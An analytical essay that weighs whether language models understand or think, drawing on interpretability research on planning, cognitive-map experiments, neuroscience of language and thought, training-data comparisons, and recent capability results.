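Somers notes that Anthropic's research on Claude had not gone through peer review. Independent replication would be more useful than peer review, but outsiders can't fully repeat the rhyming experiment because both Claude and the tool used to study it are proprietary. Researchers have instead looked for similar planning in models that anyone can download, with mixed results.

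In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. Something inside the model must cause it to produce a particular later word, and must also cause it to write text that leads up to that word. Being able to read a future word from the model's activity isn't enough, because this would also be possible with a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning anything. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between places in a model where a rhyme can be read and places where changing the activity changes the rhyme.

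One of Hanna and Ameisen's tests used the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to produce "accountant" must first choose "an" over "a". Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where needed. Suppressing its features for the coming word worsened its performance, and boosting such features in smaller models improved theirs. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line to suit it. Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped write the original study, so this isn't a fully independent check, though other researchers can repeat it.

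*What's the plan?* (2026) is more favourable, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. But Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised when given the same poem task as Claude. On programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes didn't, even from one token to the next.

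The most direct challenge is Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme word at the line break usually made the model output that word at the start of the next line, without changing the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition and not a refutation, because the models were far smaller than Claude and the tools for finding features were different.

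Planning of this kind therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, and the evidence for it in Claude still comes from the company that makes Claude. That is a good reason to heed Kenneth Norman, a Princeton neuroscientist who builds computer models of memory. He told Somers he was worried about people going from scepticism to "totally dropping their shields", and Somers admitted he had done so. Cal Newport praised Somers for looking at how the models work inside, but someone who does that can still make too much of a few good examples. Norman was warning about overconfidence, though, and didn't identify a fault in any of the experiments.

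### Momennejad's route-finding tests

Ida Momennejad, a cognitive neuroscientist at Microsoft Research, was blunter. "Do they really do planning?" she told Somers. "Not really." Her published evidence comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight models, including GPT-4 and the first version of Claude.

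The researchers adapted experiments on how people learn routes. The originals had used pictures or videos, and the new versions were written puzzles that the models were unlikely to have seen. In one, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds 50. The best choice is room 2. Then the doors change, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, and the best choice becomes room 1. Other versions added shortcuts and blocked doors, or replaced the rooms with people and friendships. They ran each puzzle 30 times at each of three settings for randomness on the OpenAI models, and once per setting on the others.

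GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. The hardest layouts had dense clusters of rooms with few connections between clusters. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path into a neighbouring cluster, it failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10 percent of the time at the others. It invented doors, took needlessly long routes or went in loops. Yet the models could correctly list which rooms were connected. Momennejad and colleagues suggested that the models lacked a cognitive map, an internal representation of how the places fit together.

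These results were a fair reason for doubt in 2023, but they provide little evidence about current models. Even then, prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on one kind of shortcut puzzle from 0.56 to 1.00, though it didn't help on another. *GameTraversalBenchmark* (Nasir, 2024) later reported that o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 68 percent on a test of finding routes across game maps.

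A wrong route also doesn't prove that a model has no map, since people can get lost even with a map. Momennejad and colleagues proposed examining the models' internal representations next. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) did this for 11 open models. This is the same Cohen whom Somers interviewed.

The researchers gave the models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that the statements only implied. The larger models usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The researchers then ran the model on a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter named Eve, and copied the internal activity for "Eve" over the activity for "Beth" in the first family. The model named Alice as Eve's mother and treated Carol as Eve's daughter. If it had simply attached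 "daughter of Daisy" to Eve, it would have named Daisy as her mother. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family tree, so the model must have represented the places separately from the names.

Qin and colleagues also edited a small number of the stored keys and values so that a model answered that Beth's mother was Daisy, but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth. No family tree fits both answers. The edit shows that these stored items cause the model's answers, and that its map of the family can contain contradictions that a single drawing could not.

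This is strong evidence against Momennejad's suggestion that models have no map, and it may help explain the failures she saw. The models mostly stored each relationship as a separate link and joined the links only when a question required it. A model that works this way could list every door correctly and still fail when a route required it to chain many doors together. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models, and models that write out their reasoning, may do better because they have more room for this kind of search. But their puzzles had only three names and two stated relationships, while Momennejad's clustered layouts had 15 or 16 locations. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism works at that size.

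## Do the differences between models and brains defeat the claim?

The differences between language models and brains mostly don't defeat Somers's claim. Models differ from brains in what they learn from, how much of it they need and whether they keep changing afterwards. These are good reasons to doubt that models think as people do, but weaker reasons to doubt that they understand anything, because neither of Somers's definitions requires a system to learn like a person or be built like a brain. Somers raises most of these differences himself.

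### Language without thought

About three weeks after Somers's essay came out, Benjamin Riley published "Large Language Mistake" in The Verge. Riley founded Cognitive Resonance, a venture that aims to improve people's understanding of human cognition and generative AI. He was answering the heads of AI companies who predict superintelligence, and he doesn't mention Somers. Riley argues, as quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, that neuroscience has found human thinking to be "largely independent of human language", so we have little reason to expect that better models of language will ever match human intelligence.

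Riley relies on *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), which reviews two main kinds of evidence. The first is brain imaging. Researchers locate a person's language network by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, then measure activity in those areas while the person does other tasks. The areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and working out what somebody else believes, while other parts of the brain become active.

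The second kind of evidence comes from people with aphasia, who have lost their language through a stroke or other injury. Some can still do algebra and play chess. The New York Times (2024) describes experiments in which people with aphasia saw the numbers 123 and 321 and recognised that, by the same pattern, 456 should lead to 654.

Language can also remain largely intact when reasoning is impaired. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have some degree of intellectual disability but use words and grammar almost normally. This makes fluency a questionable basis for judging whether a chatbot thinks.

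Some linguists, including Noam Chomsky, reject the conclusion. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. If Watumull is right, Riley's premise is false.

But Riley's conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true. Suppose a story says that Anna put her keys in a drawer and went out, Ben moved them to a shelf, and Anna came back and looked in the... To predict the next word, you have to keep track of what Anna believes. People do that with brain areas outside the language network, but the result still affects which word comes next. Learning something about beliefs would therefore help a system predict the words.

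*The Larger Language Mistake*, an online rebuttal to Riley, argues that separate brain networks for language and thought don't imply that the two carry separate information. Fedorenko and her co-authors write that language "reflects" human cognition, and a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects. Riley also observed that people can still think without language, while a language model without language is nothing. The rebuttal replies that a brain without neural activity is nothing either.

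The rebuttal is less convincing about knowledge that people can't easily put into words, such as how to ride a bike. It argues that a system could infer what riding involves from a detailed enough description, but a person could infer all that and still fall off. It also reports that Claude read a parody paper in which "chicken" replaces every content word, and inferred that the original subject was image or video compression. The rebuttal gives no independent evidence that this was correct, and because the parody is well known, Claude may have seen discussions of it in training.

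Fedorenko's later work gives Riley only partial support. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain's language network understands only shallowly. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. On their account, deep understanding requires the network to pass information to areas that model minds, objects and places. They acknowledge that strong evidence so far covers very few of these areas and is clearest for thinking about other people's beliefs.

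Riley's argument depends on a language model being like the brain's language network alone. Casto and colleagues make that comparison, but for early models such as GPT-2. In a version of their paper dated November 2026, they write that larger models trained only on text can develop separate specialisations for language and for other kinds of cognition, without anyone building them in. They leave open whether models need extra components for deep understanding.

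Fedorenko, whom Somers had also interviewed, told him she "never thought we'd have models that are good enough" to help her study how brains process language. She was praising the models as research tools, which doesn't commit her to the view that they think.

She has since found a similarity between people and newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. MIT News reports that a team she led compared how much work these models and people put into the same kinds of problem. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports that the length of a model's reasoning predicted how long people took to respond, both within one kind of problem and across different kinds. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, argued more broadly in 2026 that model and human cognition are alike. A match in difficulty is modest evidence for that, since a longer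 sum takes more steps by almost any method, including a mechanical adding machine's. Somers doesn't need models to be that similar to people, because Hofstadter's remark to him allowed for an alien kind of thinking.

### Trillions of words

Somers calls learning efficiency perhaps the most consequential unsolved problem in AI. He writes that GPT-4 was trained on trillions of words, while children need only a few million to become fluent. His figure for children may be low, since a child who hears 12,000 words a day hears about 22 million by the age of five. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is still about half a million times as many.

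This overstates the gap in one respect, because the model was learning dozens of languages, medicine and programming as well as how to talk. GPT-2 trained on far less text, though still more than a person meets in a lifetime. Tenenbaum's *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) credits even models of that size with what he calls formal competence, or an implicit grasp of the rules of a language. He thinks they fall far short on functional competence, which means combining language with abilities such as causal reasoning and understanding other people.

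The Hacker News commenter who wanted to measure intelligence by output relative to input was thinking of this gap. He counted all the training data as input, and said he would be more impressed by an art student who aced a hard calculus test than by a mathematics student who did. Others answered that evolution has served as training data for humans, a point Somers also makes in passing. One opponent found this ridiculous, objecting that our ancestors spent nearly all that time running around, eating and having sex, and that there were no books in the jungle. Another commenter pointed out that genes are more like a recipe for a brain than a blueprint.

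Others appealed to the senses. One compared judging a model without its training data to depriving a person of every sense from birth and then calling them unintelligent. Rough estimates of the amount of data involved help in assessing both replies. The figure for sight assumes the eyes send the brain about a megabyte a second for twelve hours a day.

| Source of information | Approximate size |
|---|---|
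| Text used to train DeepSeek-V3 | 59,000 GB |
| What a child sees by the age of five | 79,000 GB |
| Words a child hears by the age of five | 0.13 GB |
| The human genome | 0.8 GB |

The genome is far too small to hold a library of ancestral experience, so evolution must instead have supplied a good way of learning. That includes what Somers calls inductive biases, such as a baby's expectation that the world is made of objects. This fits well with Eric Baum's argument in his book that evolution compressed a great deal about the world into the compact program in our DNA.

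Sight makes up the difference in volume, but much of what we see is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk. A reader on Slashdot complained that AI talks about colour as a blind person does. Another replied that blind people understand the consequences of colour quite well but are worse at knowing which colour a particular thing is. If so, a learner can get a good deal of understanding, though not all of it, from other people's words.

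The models do depend on those words. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao told Somers that they work because they are "piggybacking on language", which already contains human concepts. Tenenbaum goes further and argues that intelligence begins with an innate ability to model the world. He notes that a mouse can learn its way around new surroundings with no language and a brain about a thousandth the size of ours. He would use language models mainly to translate sentences into programs that reason about probabilities. He has spent 25 years building probabilistic models of this kind, so he has a stake in the outcome, but he also calls the industry's approach a bet worth pursuing.

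None of this settles whether a trained model understands. Somebody who takes ten years to learn chess may eventually understand it as well as a prodigy who took two. But the amount of training data still matters, because the more text a model is trained on, the more likely that text is to contain the answer to a given question.

### A network that stops changing

Reading a book slightly changes a person's brain, but talking to a chatbot doesn't change the connection strengths in its network, which stay as they were at the end of training. Somers writes that if you tell a model about yourself, it saves a note such as "The user has a toddler and is studying French" and reads it before later conversations. He calls this a crude substitute for learning and contrasts it with a theory that the sleeping brain replays selected memories to train the neocortex, so that you wake up seeing things slightly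 differently. Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told him that if the goal is to match human minds, "we're not training the systems in the right way".

Cal Newport draws larger conclusions from the fact that a deployed model's network doesn't change. In his criticism of Bret Weinstein, he infers that such a model can't plan, be conscious, run experiments, learn, want anything or regard one outcome as better than another. But he accepts in the same post that a fixed network can hold "an impressive amount of understanding and knowledge", so he doesn't regard the lack of change as a problem for Somers's claim.

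Most of his inferences don't follow from the fact that a model's connection strengths are fixed. The activity running through those connections still depends on everything in the conversation so far. The family of Alice, Beth and Carol was new to the models that answered questions about it, yet they worked out its structure without any change to their connections. This is a kind of learning, though it is lost when the conversation ends unless software saves it. A chess program with fixed code can also rank one position above another, and if that isn't wanting, the reason must be something other than the fixed code.

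After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, and nobody concluded that he had stopped thinking. The comparison with language models isn't exact, because Molaison could still learn new physical skills with practice.

One of Newport's readers replied that agent software runs a model in a feedback loop. Another suggested that an AI system could have separate "engines" for inquiry, searching for data and reasoning, whereas in a person these form one interconnected whole. A Hacker News commenter rejects the feedback loop idea, arguing that feeding a model its own output is a new run with new input, and no more a loop than asking it a new question. That seems wrong, because someone doing long division on paper also writes down a result, looks at it and carries on, and the paper lets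 them finish a calculation they couldn't hold in their head.

A game of hangman shows what the loop is for. A reader on Slashdot asked GPT-5 to think of a word and let him guess the letters. It accepted some guesses, rejected others, and eventually congratulated him on finding "wailm". When he pointed out that this isn't a word, it replied that it had improvised. The reader concluded that the model can't choose a word in advance, but it is safer to conclude that nothing made it stick to one, because it hadn't written one down. Software that let the model save a word in a file hidden from the player would largely fix the problem without changing the network. So it matters whether you are asking about the network or the whole system, and Newport's argument is only about the network.

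### A year of progress

Somers also rejected Dario Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level AI by 2027 because, he wrote, the models "aren't improving that fast". He thought the gains from making models larger were levelling off and that developers were running short of good data. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seemed to him only an incremental improvement and a profound disappointment.

He was wrong about the pace. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that the figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. METR estimates that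 the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). One proof doesn't fulfil Amodei's forecast, which also covered biology, engineering and writing, but the forecast no longer looks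 like science fiction for mathematics, at least.

Somers's mistake does not affect his main argument, which was about models that existed in 2025. But the proof does not show that he was right about thinking. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, but not how anybody found the steps, and the method may not have involved thought. Hofstadter came to a similar conclusion about chess in 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a game largely by examining enormous numbers of positions. He said that he used to believe chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

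Still, Deep Blue could only play chess, and no computer could find a proof of this size by trying every possible sequence of steps. Something had to pick out promising ideas from a vast number of useless ones, which is close to Hofstadter's "seeing as". The proof is therefore better evidence for Somers's claim than a win at chess would be. But Alpöge did some of the picking himself by guiding the approach, and researchers would have to trace Claude's activity while it worked to find out how it did the rest. The proof also has no bearing on whether thinking requires experience.

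The proof weakens Riley's argument more. He argued that scientists make great advances when they become dissatisfied with existing ideas, that a model has no reason to become dissatisfied, and that the most likely result is "nothing more than a common-sense repository". But mathematicians had sought this proof for more than 160 years, so it is not common sense. Riley could reply that Einstein overturned a way of thinking, while the proof only answers an old question, but most human scientists also fall far short of Einstein's standard.

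A model's ability in one area is also a poor guide to its ability in another. Tenenbaum notes that o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason, scored as high as the top 0.1 percent of American students on the AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, but couldn't play noughts and crosses. A year later GPT-5.2 got every AIME question right but scored less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders. Both models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may not fail in the same places. Still, you could safely assume that a teenager with a perfect AIME score would find the younger children's contest easy, but you would have to check whether a model did.
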